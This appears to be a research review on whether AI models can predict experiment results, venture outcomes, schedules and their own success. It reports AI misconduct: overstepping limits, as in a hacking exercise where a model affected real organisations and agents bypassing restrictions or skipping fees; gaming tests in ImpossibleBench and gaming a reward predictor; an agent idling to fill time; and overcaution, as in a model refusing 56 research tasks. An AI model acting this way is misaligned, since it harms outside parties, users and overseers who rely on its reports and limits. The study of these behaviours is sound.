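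Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a hacking exercise run by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), it took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organisations. However, the model had been instructed to attack something. Anthropic had said of earlier incidents in similar exercises that such behaviour was unlikely in ordinary use, and that the models had sometimes tried to stop the task.

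*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that monitoring found the model getting round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its completions (individual outputs). This is compatible with the high cheating rates in ImpossibleBench, because most completions never run into a restriction and a single task can involve hundreds of them. A tiny share of all completions could still be a large share of those where something blocks the agent.

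### Impossible or only forbidden

Nobody can fit a 20,000 GB partition on a 54 GB disk, whatever permission they have, but anyone who pays can get data that is behind a fee. An agent that takes this data without paying has correctly judged that the task can be done, but has done it in a way it had no right to.

Better judgment about feasibility should help with impossible tasks, since an agent that recognises the size of the disk has no reason to edit the disk's layout. It may not help when the obstacle is a rule, and could make things worse if it helps an agent find more workarounds. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. To prevent forbidden workarounds, an agent must either respect limits or be subject to controls it can't bypass.

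In ImpossibleBench, a model can pass the tests only by cheating, which is forbidden. A model with a high score may therefore still have noticed the contradiction. GPT-5's use of a value that equals everything suggests that it had, since ordinary code would have no use for such a value.

If a task is impossible, the agent should tell the user what rules it out. If the only obstacle is a fee or a missing permission, the agent should name it, because the user may be able to pay or grant access. Saying only that the task "can't be done" in that case would make the user give up on something that a short reply could resolve.

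### Giving up too early

An agent that stopped at the first sign of trouble would abandon a lot of work it could have finished. Kumar and colleagues searched their desktop agent's reasoning for phrases such as "not working" and "different approach", and found them in 59 of the 71 failed runs but also in 131 of the 290 successful ones.

An agent's failure at a task isn't good evidence that the task is impossible. When Kumar and colleagues replaced only the planner with a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, the system completed 23 of the 70 tasks it had previously failed. If the original agent had declared all 70 impossible, it would have been wrong about at least 23.

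Roughly 5% of the supposedly infeasible FeasiGen tasks were probably doable, mostly with a substitute tool, so an agent that continued with them may have been right. These tasks could account for at most about five percentage points of GPT-5.5's 23.5% false acceptance rate. The mislabeling matters more for training, because an agent rewarded for stopping whenever its usual tool is missing would learn not to try substitutes such as the wiki.

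## Can models predict which experiments will work?

A coding agent can try an idea in seconds, but a chemist may need weeks to make and test a compound, and training a language model can occupy expensive chips for days. Knowing in advance which experiments are worth running is therefore useful. A competent laboratory can usually carry out the procedure, but it can't be sure the experiment will achieve its aim, such as a higher yield or a more accurate model.

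To test this, researchers hide the results of completed experiments and ask a model to predict them. Scores vary widely. In one test from April 2026, models answered about a fifth of questions about natural science correctly, while in some tests on AI research, models have outperformed human experts.

### Physics, biology and chemistry

In *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tested whether 15 models could predict the outcomes of 405 experiments from papers published after March 2025. The models were given a description of each experiment's set-up and measurements and, depending on the question, answered with a multiple-choice option, a short text or a number. They had no web search, so they couldn't look up the papers.

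The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right. Human experts, who answered questions in their own subfields, got about 20%. Both results are low, since guessing on the multiple-choice questions alone would give 10% to 13%.

The experts and the models also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. The experts' ratings were a much better guide to which of their answers to trust. Their accuracy rose from about 5% at the lowest rating to about 80% at the highest, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20% whatever rating they gave. A laboratory could use the experts' ratings, but not the models', to decide which experiments it might skip. It couldn't skip many, because no more than about a fifth of the experts' answers can have had the top rating if their accuracy averaged 20% overall and was at least 5% at every rating.

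The models did better on questions that the experts rated as predictable, but the models' own ratings didn't show which of their answers were more trustworthy. Background knowledge chosen by experts raised the models' accuracy by about three percentage points, while background that the models wrote themselves usually lowered it.

The strongest models in that test included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Science Prediction Universe* (Tu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in November and gave them far more help. Each agent had up to eight hours, internet access and a graphics processor to rank a set of experiments by their results. In one task, agents ranked 13 versions of a chemical reaction by yield. The versions differed only in the base added.

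On 100 tasks from published papers, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average rank correlation, 0.478, but it refused 56 tasks on safety grounds. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.431 on all 100, and the lowest-scoring model scored 0.227. In a typical run, the agent put 64% of pairs in the right order, where chance would give 50%. These scores may understate what the models can do in general, because Tu and colleagues left out results that simply rose or fell with one quantity and chose most of the tasks partly for their difficulty.

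They also used 16 tasks from unpublished laboratory work, which no model could have seen, and chose them without looking at model scores. Two of these tasks concerned battery electrolytes, and the agents predicted one property of the liquids well and another poorly. Every configuration scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when ranking the liquids by how well they conducted ions, but between −0.55 and 0.07 when ranking them by the range of voltages they could withstand.

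The agents' expectations were little help in telling these cases apart. In 63 reports, the agent stated the rank correlation it expected. The median expectation was 0.61 and the median result was 0.49. The correlation between expectations and results was only 0.13. The agents typically calculated some property of each candidate and ranked by that. They often checked whether the ranking changed when they varied their assumptions, but they didn't check whether the property determined the measured result.

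GPT-6 Astra also scored no better at its highest effort setting than at medium, though it took about 4.8 times as long. Asking a second model wouldn't help much either, because the agents' rankings agreed more with one another (0.52) than with the measurements (0.33). One habit they shared was assuming steady trends. When experiments differed in something like temperature or concentration, a quarter of the submitted rankings followed that variable almost exactly, compared with 11% of the real rankings.

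### Choosing between two research ideas

In AI research, the usual test has a model pick the better of two ideas. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) collected pairs of ideas that a paper had compared on the same goal, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its rules. The winner was the idea that did better on most benchmarks. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it search earlier papers. It then picked the winner in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, each with at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's training data ended.

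Without that training, GPT-4.1 scored 51.9%, and the reasoning model o3 did about the same. Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and gave credit only if the model picked the right idea both times. They call these scores no better than guessing, but guessing separately each time would score only 25%. Guessing once per pair and keeping the same answer would score 50%. The untrained models may therefore have had some ability to judge the ideas but lost points by changing their answers when the order changed.

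Wen and colleagues also compared the trained system with 25 researchers on a small sample of 45 pairs about language models. Five researchers judged each pair, each spending about nine minutes on it. Their majority choice was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). The best researcher on each topic was picked after the results were known, and together these researchers got 27 right, only two fewer than the system.

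Researchers rarely publish a new method that performs worse than an old one, so a model tested on published papers could do well just by picking the newer idea. The trained system's accuracy was about the same whether the newer or the older idea had performed better, which suggests that it wasn't doing this.

A stronger check used 35 unpublished projects, about half of them proposed by a language model and the rest by researchers. Other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each one. Excluding ties, the system correctly predicted whether the new idea or its baseline would perform better in 21 of 33 cases (63.6%). Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, so the result is encouraging but weak.

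Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan showed in a 2026 follow-up, *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, that small models can learn the task too. They built 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards and trained a model with 8 billion parameters. It scored 77.1% under the same strict rule, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without special training. The small model was more accurate when the gap between the ideas was larger, with 71% right on the closer pairs and 86% on those about twice as far apart.

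However, the training and test pairs came from the same years, so the models could have read about some of the results beforehand. On 705 newer pairs from fields other than language processing, the best trained version scored 49% and GPT-5 scored 46%. This drop could be due to the change of field or to the models having no remembered results to rely on. The training did carry over to the 2025 study's test pairs, on which the best version scored 67.5%.

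Even modestly accurate predictions can save work if the agent then tests the ideas it favours. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model that was also given a checked analysis of the data chose the better of two solutions to data problems 61.5% of the time. An agent that used these predictions to decide what to run reached its final performance six times faster. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller benefit. Predicting which solution to run raised a research agent's average score from 0.684 to 0.711, and letting the predictor run small pilot experiments raised it to 0.729.

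### How large will the effect be?

A researcher with limited computing time also wants to know how much an idea will help. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict the new score after each of 269 changes to programs for past machine-learning competitions. One change added a second model to the program and averaged the two models' predictions, which cut the error score from 0.432 to 0.361.

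Claude Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of the changes, and GPT-6 Astra for 76%. They were less accurate at predicting the size of the effect. The real outcomes accounted for 49% of the variation in Opus 5.5's predictions and 38% in GPT-6 Astra's. All five models underestimated large effects. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted an improvement of about 1.2 standard deviations.

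The 82% may overstate how well models can predict the results of ordinary research. Bansal and colleagues asked for half of the ideas to make the score worse, so that the set of results would be balanced. They wanted these ideas to be plausible, but a model may still spot an idea designed to make the score worse more easily than one that fails although its author expected it to work.

Underestimating the effects matters less when the aim is to pick the best idea from a long list, because only the order counts. Using a simple statistical model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranked first would deliver about 70% of the gain from the best idea. They found no sign that models were more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas.

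Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, used a different measure of error for 1,173 experiments in AI research. The model was given a description of each experiment, along with the earlier experiments in the same project and their scores, and predicted the experiment's score. They divided each error by the average change between earlier scores, because a one-point error is more serious in a project whose scores barely change than in one whose scores vary widely.

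For example, suppose a project's first three experiments scored 60, 66 and 64. The changes were 6 and 2, which average 4. If the next experiment scores 68 and the model predicted 67, its error is 1 and its scaled error is 0.25. Predicting the last score again would give a scaled error of 1, and predicting the best score so far would give 0.5.

| Forecast | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Repeat the last score | 0.608 |
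| Repeat the best score so far | 0.561 |
| Estimated noise floor | 0.211 |

The noise floor exists because the same experiment doesn't always give the same score. Jaffe and Sherburn reran 24 experiments nine times each and calculated that even a forecaster who knew every experiment's true average would have an error of 0.211. The real floor is probably higher, since their estimate leaves out differences in how a programmer might implement the same description.

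The models closed about half the gap between the error from repeating the last score and the noise floor, which implies an error of roughly 0.41. They closed about 43% of the gap when it is measured from the better of the two simple forecasts. The models showed real skill, but they also had the project's earlier results to work from, unlike the models in SciPredict.

### Designing experiments with feedback

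TasteVal mainly tested experiment design. A model or human expert proposed an experiment, a coding agent (Claude Opus 4.8 in every attempt) ran it and reported the result, and the model or expert then chose what to try next. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 AI chip. At least two of the 24 experts attempted each of the eight tasks, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best expert attempt on each task as the baseline.

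A model's multiplier is the computing time an expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the computing time the model needed to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the model's multiplier was 2. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.30, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. The difference was mostly due to the experts' pay.

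A model can do well at this design work without being a very good forecaster. A wrong prediction uses up a few hours of computing, and then the model sees the result, drops the idea and tries another. The tasks also gave quick, clear scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid how they scored the work on four of them, Claude Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts didn't attempt this harder version, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with them under equal conditions.

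The models were worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the strongest experts first measured how much scores varied between identical runs, then ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it could easily mistake random variation for improvement.

### Records of past experiments

Predictions improved most when the model was shown the results of past experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,653 experiments on nine AI systems. Each record describes a change to one system, such as a different mix of training data, and how much the system's performance improved or worsened. The researchers put some of these records in the prompt and asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of other changes.

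In the table, the "same system" results use records from the system in question and are averaged over five systems. The "other systems" results use records only from different systems and are averaged over five language models at an early stage of training. The two simple statistical methods had the same records as the language model.

| Predictor | Rank correlation, same system | Rank correlation, other systems |
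|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 without records | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| Copying the most similar past experiments | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ridge regression | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 5 with records | 0.77 | 0.73 |

Records from the same system raised the average from 0.506 to 0.774. On a system for training models to write code, just 34 records raised the correlation from 0.48 to 0.62.

Extra reasoning helped much less than records did. On one small language model, raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest setting to the highest improved the correlation from 0.609 to 0.648, while adding records at the lowest setting improved it to 0.892. Records also mattered more than the choice of model in that test. The weakest of 13 models with records scored 0.638, slightly above the strongest model without them, which scored 0.621.

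Part of that gain probably came from test experiments that resembled ones in the records. On the same small language model, just copying the outcomes of similar experiments gave a correlation of 0.78. But similarity can't explain the whole benefit of the records, because the correlation still rose from 0.628 to 0.729 when Wang and colleagues used records from other systems and removed near-duplicates of the test experiments.

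Predictions based on past results can be wrong when they don't account for differences between systems. Variants of a training method called Muon had mostly helped elsewhere, so the copying method predicted that a variant would help a model called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. Opus 5 predicted almost exactly how much worse it would get, without any records.

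The better predictions also led to better choices. When Opus 5 had to pick three of 16 experiments to run, the gain lost by missing the best one was 58% smaller on average if it had records from the same system. Over eight rounds of choosing and running experiments, starting with records made the final improvement 15.8% larger.

A model that predicts results from a fixed set of records can become unreliable when another model is trained to score well on its predictions. In *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026), Lin, Wang and colleagues trained a model to propose experiments and rewarded it for the gains that a second model predicted from 100 past records. The predictor ranked pairs of new proposals correctly 72% of the time early in training but only 37% by the end, worse than chance, because the proposer had learned to favour ideas that the predictor overrated. Accuracy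 stayed at 61% or above when the researchers regularly ran some of the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the records.

### Why the fields seem to disagree

Some of the difference comes from the question format. A guesser who sticks to one answer per pair is right half the time, but will almost never guess a number within the narrow range counted as correct. When Sehwag and colleagues replaced multiple-choice questions with free-text ones about the same experiments, accuracy fell. The scores of 20% in natural science and 64% in AI research are therefore weak evidence about which field is more predictable.

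The gap looks much smaller when the same model is scored on the same measure. Claude Opus 5 averaged a rank correlation of 0.42 on the published laboratory tasks and 0.51 on the five AI systems when it had no records. The comparison is rough because Tu and colleagues selected difficult tasks and the two studies ranked different numbers of experiments. Still, it gives little reason to think AI research is far easier to predict.

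The tests also gave models very different access to past results. Wang and colleagues supplied results from up to 536 experiments on the same system. Tu and colleagues barred agents from using results of the same type of experiment because the agents might otherwise have found the answers online. The background knowledge in SciPredict came from earlier papers rather than a long series of trials with the same equipment. A working chemist usually has notes on last month's reactions, so the laboratory tests may understate how well a model with those notes would predict the next reaction.

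The age of the models tested explains some of the remaining difference, though newer models haven't solved the problem. The 2025 study of paired ideas used GPT-4.1 and o3, and the newest models in SciPredict were about a year old by December 2026. The choice of model can matter a great deal. On the same set of machine-learning ideas, the outcomes accounted for 49% of the variation in Opus 5.5's predictions but only 13% for Kimi K3. Opus 5.5 was also the best model on the laboratory tasks, but its rankings there were often wrong, and its refusals left most of the biology and all of the medicine untested.

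## Can models predict how ventures and schedules will turn out?

Ventures and building projects depend on customers, lenders or builders, unlike a chemical reaction, whose yield a chemist can usually check within weeks of predicting it. Judging them mostly means answering the last question about the piano, whether the plan will succeed with the time, money and cooperation available. People are often too optimistic about this, but there is a well-known way to correct for it.

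### The last ten kitchens

In 1994 the psychologists Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average, the students expected to need 34 days and took 56. Even their estimates for the case where everything went as badly as possible averaged 49 days.

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had earlier named this tendency the planning fallacy. They argued that people picture the steps of their own project and neglect how similar projects have gone. They proposed starting forecasts from those past outcomes. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies cost overruns on large infrastructure projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting.

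Suppose a builder estimates that a new kitchen will take ten weeks. The builder's records of ten similar kitchens give the actual time divided by the original estimate (the numbers are invented):

0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.7, 2.0, 2.4

The median of this list is 1.35, so the corrected estimate is 13.5 weeks. Eight of the ten kitchens took no more than 1.7 times the estimate, so allowing 17 weeks gives a customer roughly an 80% chance of having a working kitchen by then. The method needs records of comparable projects, including any the builder abandoned, and people can disagree about which projects are comparable.

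The correction is also the same for every kitchen, so a model improves on it only if it can predict which projects will do better or worse than others of their kind.

### Thirty live Kickstarter projects

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested this on 30 American technology projects that were raising money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter. All the projects had launched after the models' training data ended. GPT-5 summarized each one in about 500 words, leaving out its name and the money raised so far. The forecasts were made over three days around 1 November 2025, and the researchers deposited them in a public archive before the results were known.

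Each of 19 models compared 30 projects in pairs and predicted which project in each pair would raise more money. Each model was given all 435 pairs in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons, and its ranking ordered the projects by number of wins. The researchers also recruited 346 managers, who made three comparisons each, and three investors with MBA training, who each ranked all 30 projects on camera without using any technology.

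| Forecaster | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers, combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

(Elsewhere the paper puts the best investor at roughly 60% of pairs, but 67% fits the correlation better.)

The models clearly did well, but the size of their lead over people is uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of 19 models on only 30 projects, so luck probably helped it. Its lead over the best investor had a p-value of 0.063, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The managers' result comes from one ranking that combined 346 people's separate judgments, so it doesn't show how well a typical manager would rank all 30 projects. Investors also normally see more than 500 words about a project and can ask questions.

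The managers did much better at finding the biggest successes. The published averages imply that the top five projects raised about 88% of all the money. The managers' five favourites raised 85% as much as the true top five, the same as the leading models' picks. The best investor's five raised 50%. For someone funding five projects, finding the biggest successes matters more than ranking the other 25.

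In a second sample of 26 projects, which closed in November and December 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had a correlation of about 0.69 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 0.63. Correlations were generally lower than in the first sample, partly because eight projects raised less than $100 and were hard to tell apart. The second sample adds evidence of the models' skill, but it doesn't test whether they outperform people because no people took part. The paper is a draft from February 2026, and a search found no later version.

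Money raised measures demand. It doesn't show whether the team could build the product or deliver it on time. Backers pay before the product exists, so an impossible gadget with an appealing description could rank first. The amount raised also doesn't show whether the campaign succeeded, because Kickstarter pays out only if a project reaches its goal. In the second sample, a phone case that raised $26,113 towards a goal of $75,000 ranks above software that raised $26,000 and met its goal of $25,000.

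### How answers leak into tests

Most tests of venture forecasting use ventures that have already succeeded or failed. Researchers can therefore test a model on thousands of cases without waiting for outcomes, but the model's input or training data can contain information about those outcomes.

The clearest example is *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026), which asked four models whether large cancer trials would run to completion. This is close to a feasibility question, since trials often stop because they can't recruit enough patients or run out of funding. Claude Opus 5.5 reached an AUROC of 0.92 on 675 past trials, about three quarters of which had been completed.

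The enrolment figure in the trial records partly revealed whether a trial had been stopped, because for stopped trials the registry lists the number of patients enrolled before the stop. The typical stopped trial had enrolled 47% of its planned number, while the typical completed trial had slightly exceeded its plan. Dividing actual by planned enrolment gave an AUROC of 0.755 without any model.

The models also recognised many of the trials. Fezzi removed each trial's title, enrolment and eight-digit registry number, which can't be guessed from the trial's design, then asked each model to identify the trial. Claude gave the exact registry number for 69% of the trials, and the other three models gave it for 43% to 63%.

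| Trials | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 675 past trials, full record | 0.92 | 0.87 |
| The same trials without enrolment | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 136 trials listed as finished or stopped from December 2025, without enrolment | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last row is the fairest estimate, though imperfect. GPT-5.5's training data ended on 1 December 2025, but Claude's ran to June 2026, and 93 of the 136 trials reached their final status before then. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should be largest on those 93 trials. It was only 0.01 there, compared with 0.24 on the 43 later trials that neither model could have seen. The 0.24 is very uncertain because only nine of the 43 had stopped. The newer trials may also have been harder to predict, so the drop from 0.90 to 0.72 may not be due entirely to the lack of memorized outcomes.

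A model can also rank trials fairly well and still give less accurate probabilities than a forecast based only on the past completion rate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reached an AUROC of 0.77 on the full records, but it gave a probability of exactly 0% or 100% for 85% of the trials. Its Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.223. Using the completion rate of older trials as the forecast for every trial scored 0.193.

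### Picking startups after the fact

Tests on startups can have the same problems. In Sadia and Cheng (2025), *CrunchLLM*, small models trained on company records were right more than 80% of the time about whether a startup had been bought or gone public. The records included total funding and the number of investors as of June 2025. For a company that went public years earlier, the funding total may include money it raised afterwards.

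*PHBench* (Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen, 2026) tested how well models could predict which of 67,292 product launches led to a first large funding round within 18 months. Only 0.78% did. The best of three Gemini models scored 0.034 on average precision, compared with about 0.008 expected from random ranking and 0.044 for logistic regression, a simple statistical method. Ihlamur, Griffin and Chen acknowledge that they collected the founders' follower counts in 2026, up to seven years after the launch, so successful founders could have gained many followers in the meantime. Because the language models received only numbers, without product names or descriptions, these results are weak evidence of how well a model could judge a written business plan.

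Chen, Ternasky and colleagues (2025) took more care over leaks in *VCBench*. They removed names, employers and dates from 9,000 founders' career histories, then asked models to identify 300 of the successful founders. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search identified 77% before these details were removed and 15% afterwards. A model without web search fell from 17% to about 1%. Small trials suggested that successful founders were about three times as easy to identify as unsuccessful ones, so recognising a founder is itself a clue to success.

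Of the founders GPT-4o picked, 29% had built a very successful company, meaning one that raised more than $500 million, or sold or went public for more than that. Chen and colleagues say that most of the models outperformed top investment firms, whose picks succeed 5.6% of the time. But 9% of the founders in the test were successes, compared with 1.9% in the market. If GPT-4o accepted the same shares of successful and unsuccessful founders in the real market, about 7% of its picks would succeed, which is still slightly better than the top firms.

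### Why dates alone don't settle it

A common check for leaks is to compare a model's scores on questions from before and after its training data ends. If the model does better on the older questions, the tester suspects that the answers were in its training data. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, compared scores on older and newer questions for five leading models, using only questions whose answers came after the training data ended. Four of the five still did better on the older questions. The training data legitimately covers the months just before the cutoff, so a model's forecasts get worse as events move further past it.

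Even a faint memory of an outcome can make a model's forecasts look much more accurate. Suppose a model would give a project a 40% chance of success without any memory of the outcome, and the project succeeds. Its Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.36. If a vague memory moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 70%, the score falls to 0.09, a drop three quarters as large as full knowledge would produce.

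Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CT Open*, used a stricter filter. They searched the web, news and medical databases, and dropped every clinical trial for which they found results reported before a set date. Their questions are about trial results, such as whether a drug beat the treatment it was compared with. On trials with no public results before the end of August 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each scored 73.7% on that question, where always giving the same answer would score 50%. A small neural network trained on older trials scored 67.6%. The network did better at predicting whether a trial would meet its stated target, scoring 68% against 58% for each of the two language models.

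Their results also show that a leak is hard to diagnose from scores. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 80% on the target question in an earlier set of trials, and its training data could have included some of those trials' results. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may have raised its score. But GPT-5, which they don't mark as affected, fell almost as far on the later trials, from 78% to 58%. The later questions were therefore probably harder, and any leak may have been small.

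### How long will it take?

Unlike the students, who underestimated how long their work would take, models tend to overestimate their own working time. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked models how many seconds they would need for 68 short jobs, such as writing a sorting program or a summary, then timed them. GPT-5's typical estimate was too high by a factor of 6.1, and GPT-4o's by a factor of 3.6. The study's headline figure, an overestimate of four to seven times, doesn't apply to the two small open models it tested, which typically guessed too low.

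GPT-5 seemed to judge time by how hard a job sounded. On 11 pairs where the job labelled harder was quicker, it correctly picked the slower job only twice. In one pair, a "hard" programming task took 9.4 seconds and a "medium" logic puzzle took 10.1. The time differences were small, but random guessing would have got about five or six right.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested newer models as agents on 222 tasks in software, research and office work. Each model forecast how long a task would take it, then did the task in a separate session with no time limit.

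| Agent | Median forecast | Median actual time | Forecasts too high | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | 83% | 3.8 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 66% | 2.9 times |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 63% | 2.6 times |

The kitchen method would help some of these agents more than others. Sol's forecasts averaged about three times too high, so dividing them all by three would remove much of the error. Astra's and Fable's averaged only 1.3 to 1.4 times too high, so dividing them by a single number would leave most of their error.

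The overestimates may partly reflect how long people take, since training text contains far more about human working times than about a model's own speed. In a preliminary test, an earlier Fable model estimated that tasks would take a skilled professional about four times as long as they would take the model, but the real difference may be larger.

GPT-6 Astra was much better at working for a set time than at predicting how long it would need. When told how long to work, it finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs. But keeping to a schedule doesn't necessarily mean an agent planned the work well. In 14 of the 158 runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, it appeared to finish the work and then went idle until the time was up.

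These tests cover a model's own work, mostly over minutes or hours. They don't show whether a model would overestimate how long a builder's project will take, or underestimate it after reading the builder's optimistic plan.

### Projects without a real test

We found no prospective tests of how well models predict construction costs, delivery dates, the outcomes of software projects run by people, or whether crowdfunded products reach their backers. Planners would most want a second opinion in these cases, but testing a prediction about a large construction project could take years.

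For software, the closest test found was *Story Point Estimation Using Large Language Models* (2026), which used past data from 16 projects. Story points are a team's unitless rating of how much effort a task needs relative to other tasks. Predicting them well shows that a model can match the team's judgment, which may be too optimistic, but not that it can predict when the software will be ready.

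Faster tests have to use early signs of success, which can be misleading. *YC Bench* (Benhenda, 2026) is a live contest to predict the leading startups among 196 in one intake of the Y Combinator accelerator, with results after a few months. No language model has a published score in it yet. A simple count of each company's mentions in Google results before the application deadline found 14 of the eventual top 20. But most of the startups had disclosed no sales or user figures, so the contest scored them on their later Google mentions, and for them the count mainly showed that well-known startups stayed well known.

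In 2026, CT Open began accepting forecasts for trials whose results hadn't yet been reported. A similar contest for building or software projects could record forecasts when each project was approved. The contest should include a forecast based only on similar past projects, since a planner could make one without a model. Until a model beats that forecast on live projects, the builder with ten kitchens on file has better grounds for promising 17 weeks than a model's estimate.

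## Do models know whether they can carry out a plan themselves?

The agents in AgentTime often misjudged how long their own work would take. Predicting whether the work will succeed is a separate task, and the answer depends on which model does the work. On the same 100 coding tasks in early 2026, GPT-5.2-Codex succeeded on 35%, Claude Opus 4.5 on 27% and Gemini 3 Pro on 22%.

Kaddour and colleagues, who ran that test, define the quantity to estimate as

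P(agent built on model M succeeds at task t | I)

where I is the information available at that moment. They call it P(IS), the "probability that I succeed". The forecaster is a separate agent built on the same model, so it can have different instructions and see different material. A good forecast should change as evidence comes in. An estimate of 40% before the work and 5% halfway through can both be reasonable if the agent has gone down a dead end in the meantime.

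### Before, during and after a coding task

The tasks came from SWE-bench Pro, a set of changes to real software that needed 107 lines of new or altered code on average. Before the work began, the forecaster could read the existing code but couldn't run or change it. During the work, it saw the unfinished attempt. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed change) but still couldn't run tests, though a human reviewer normally could.

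| Average estimate of success | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Three quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| After the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| After the work, told to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |

The models' estimates of success fell during the work, but the drops mostly didn't help predict which runs would fail. Claude's estimate fell by an average of 46 points in runs that succeeded and 38 points in runs that failed. An overseer who stopped the runs with the largest drops would have stopped slightly more of the successful runs than of the failed ones. Gemini was a partial exception, because its estimates separated successes from failures somewhat better from the halfway point on.

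The models' judgments tended to be worse after they saw the finished patch. The AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude, and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. None of these drops is statistically significant, because each model had only 22 to 35 successes. They also don't amount to three independent tests, because the models worked on the same 100 tasks.

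One task was to support a new dark-mode setting in the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and identified the biggest risk as getting the setting's exact name right without outside documentation. After reading the patch, it raised its estimate to 82% because the logic seemed sound, but the patch failed. Reading the patch gave little reason to discount the earlier risk, because a plausible but wrong name looks much like the correct one.

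### Telling the reviewer to look for bugs

Kaddour and colleagues also tried an adversarial review, in which the forecaster had to search for faults before giving its estimate. In one task, a patch to the book catalogue OpenLibrary was supposed to make a new identifier appear in search results, but it failed. The ordinary reviewer noted that the patch added the identifier to the list of data to fetch, and gave it an 85% chance of working. The adversarial reviewer followed the data further, found that a later function would leave the identifier out of the results, and gave the patch a 25% chance.

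Across the three models, 45% of failing patches got a success estimate of 70% or more under adversarial review, down from 72%. The reviewer may have found real faults, or it may have lowered its estimates for all patches, which would also bring the average estimate closer to the actual success rate when most patches fail.

Adversarial review seems to have lowered GPT's estimates across the board. They fell by 12 points on failing patches and 11 on working ones, so the review didn't help to tell the two apart. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates gave better calibration. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failing patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's by 16 and 8, so the review probably added some information for these two models, though the evidence is weak (p-values of 0.18 and 0.09). Claude's AUROC rose to 0.64, the same as before it had seen any patch. The review also raised the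 cost per patch from $0.23 to $0.52.

More demanding reviews can also reject good work. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that asking GPT-4o to explain its verdicts on short Python programs cut false acceptances from 19 to 0 but raised false rejections from 184 to 451. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a replication with six reviewers and more carefully checked programs, found a smaller effect. False rejections rose from 10.6% to 16.0% when the reviewers had to supply explanations and fixes. Neither study used Kaddour and colleagues' bug-hunt prompt, which may have a different effect.

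### When failure costs a dollar

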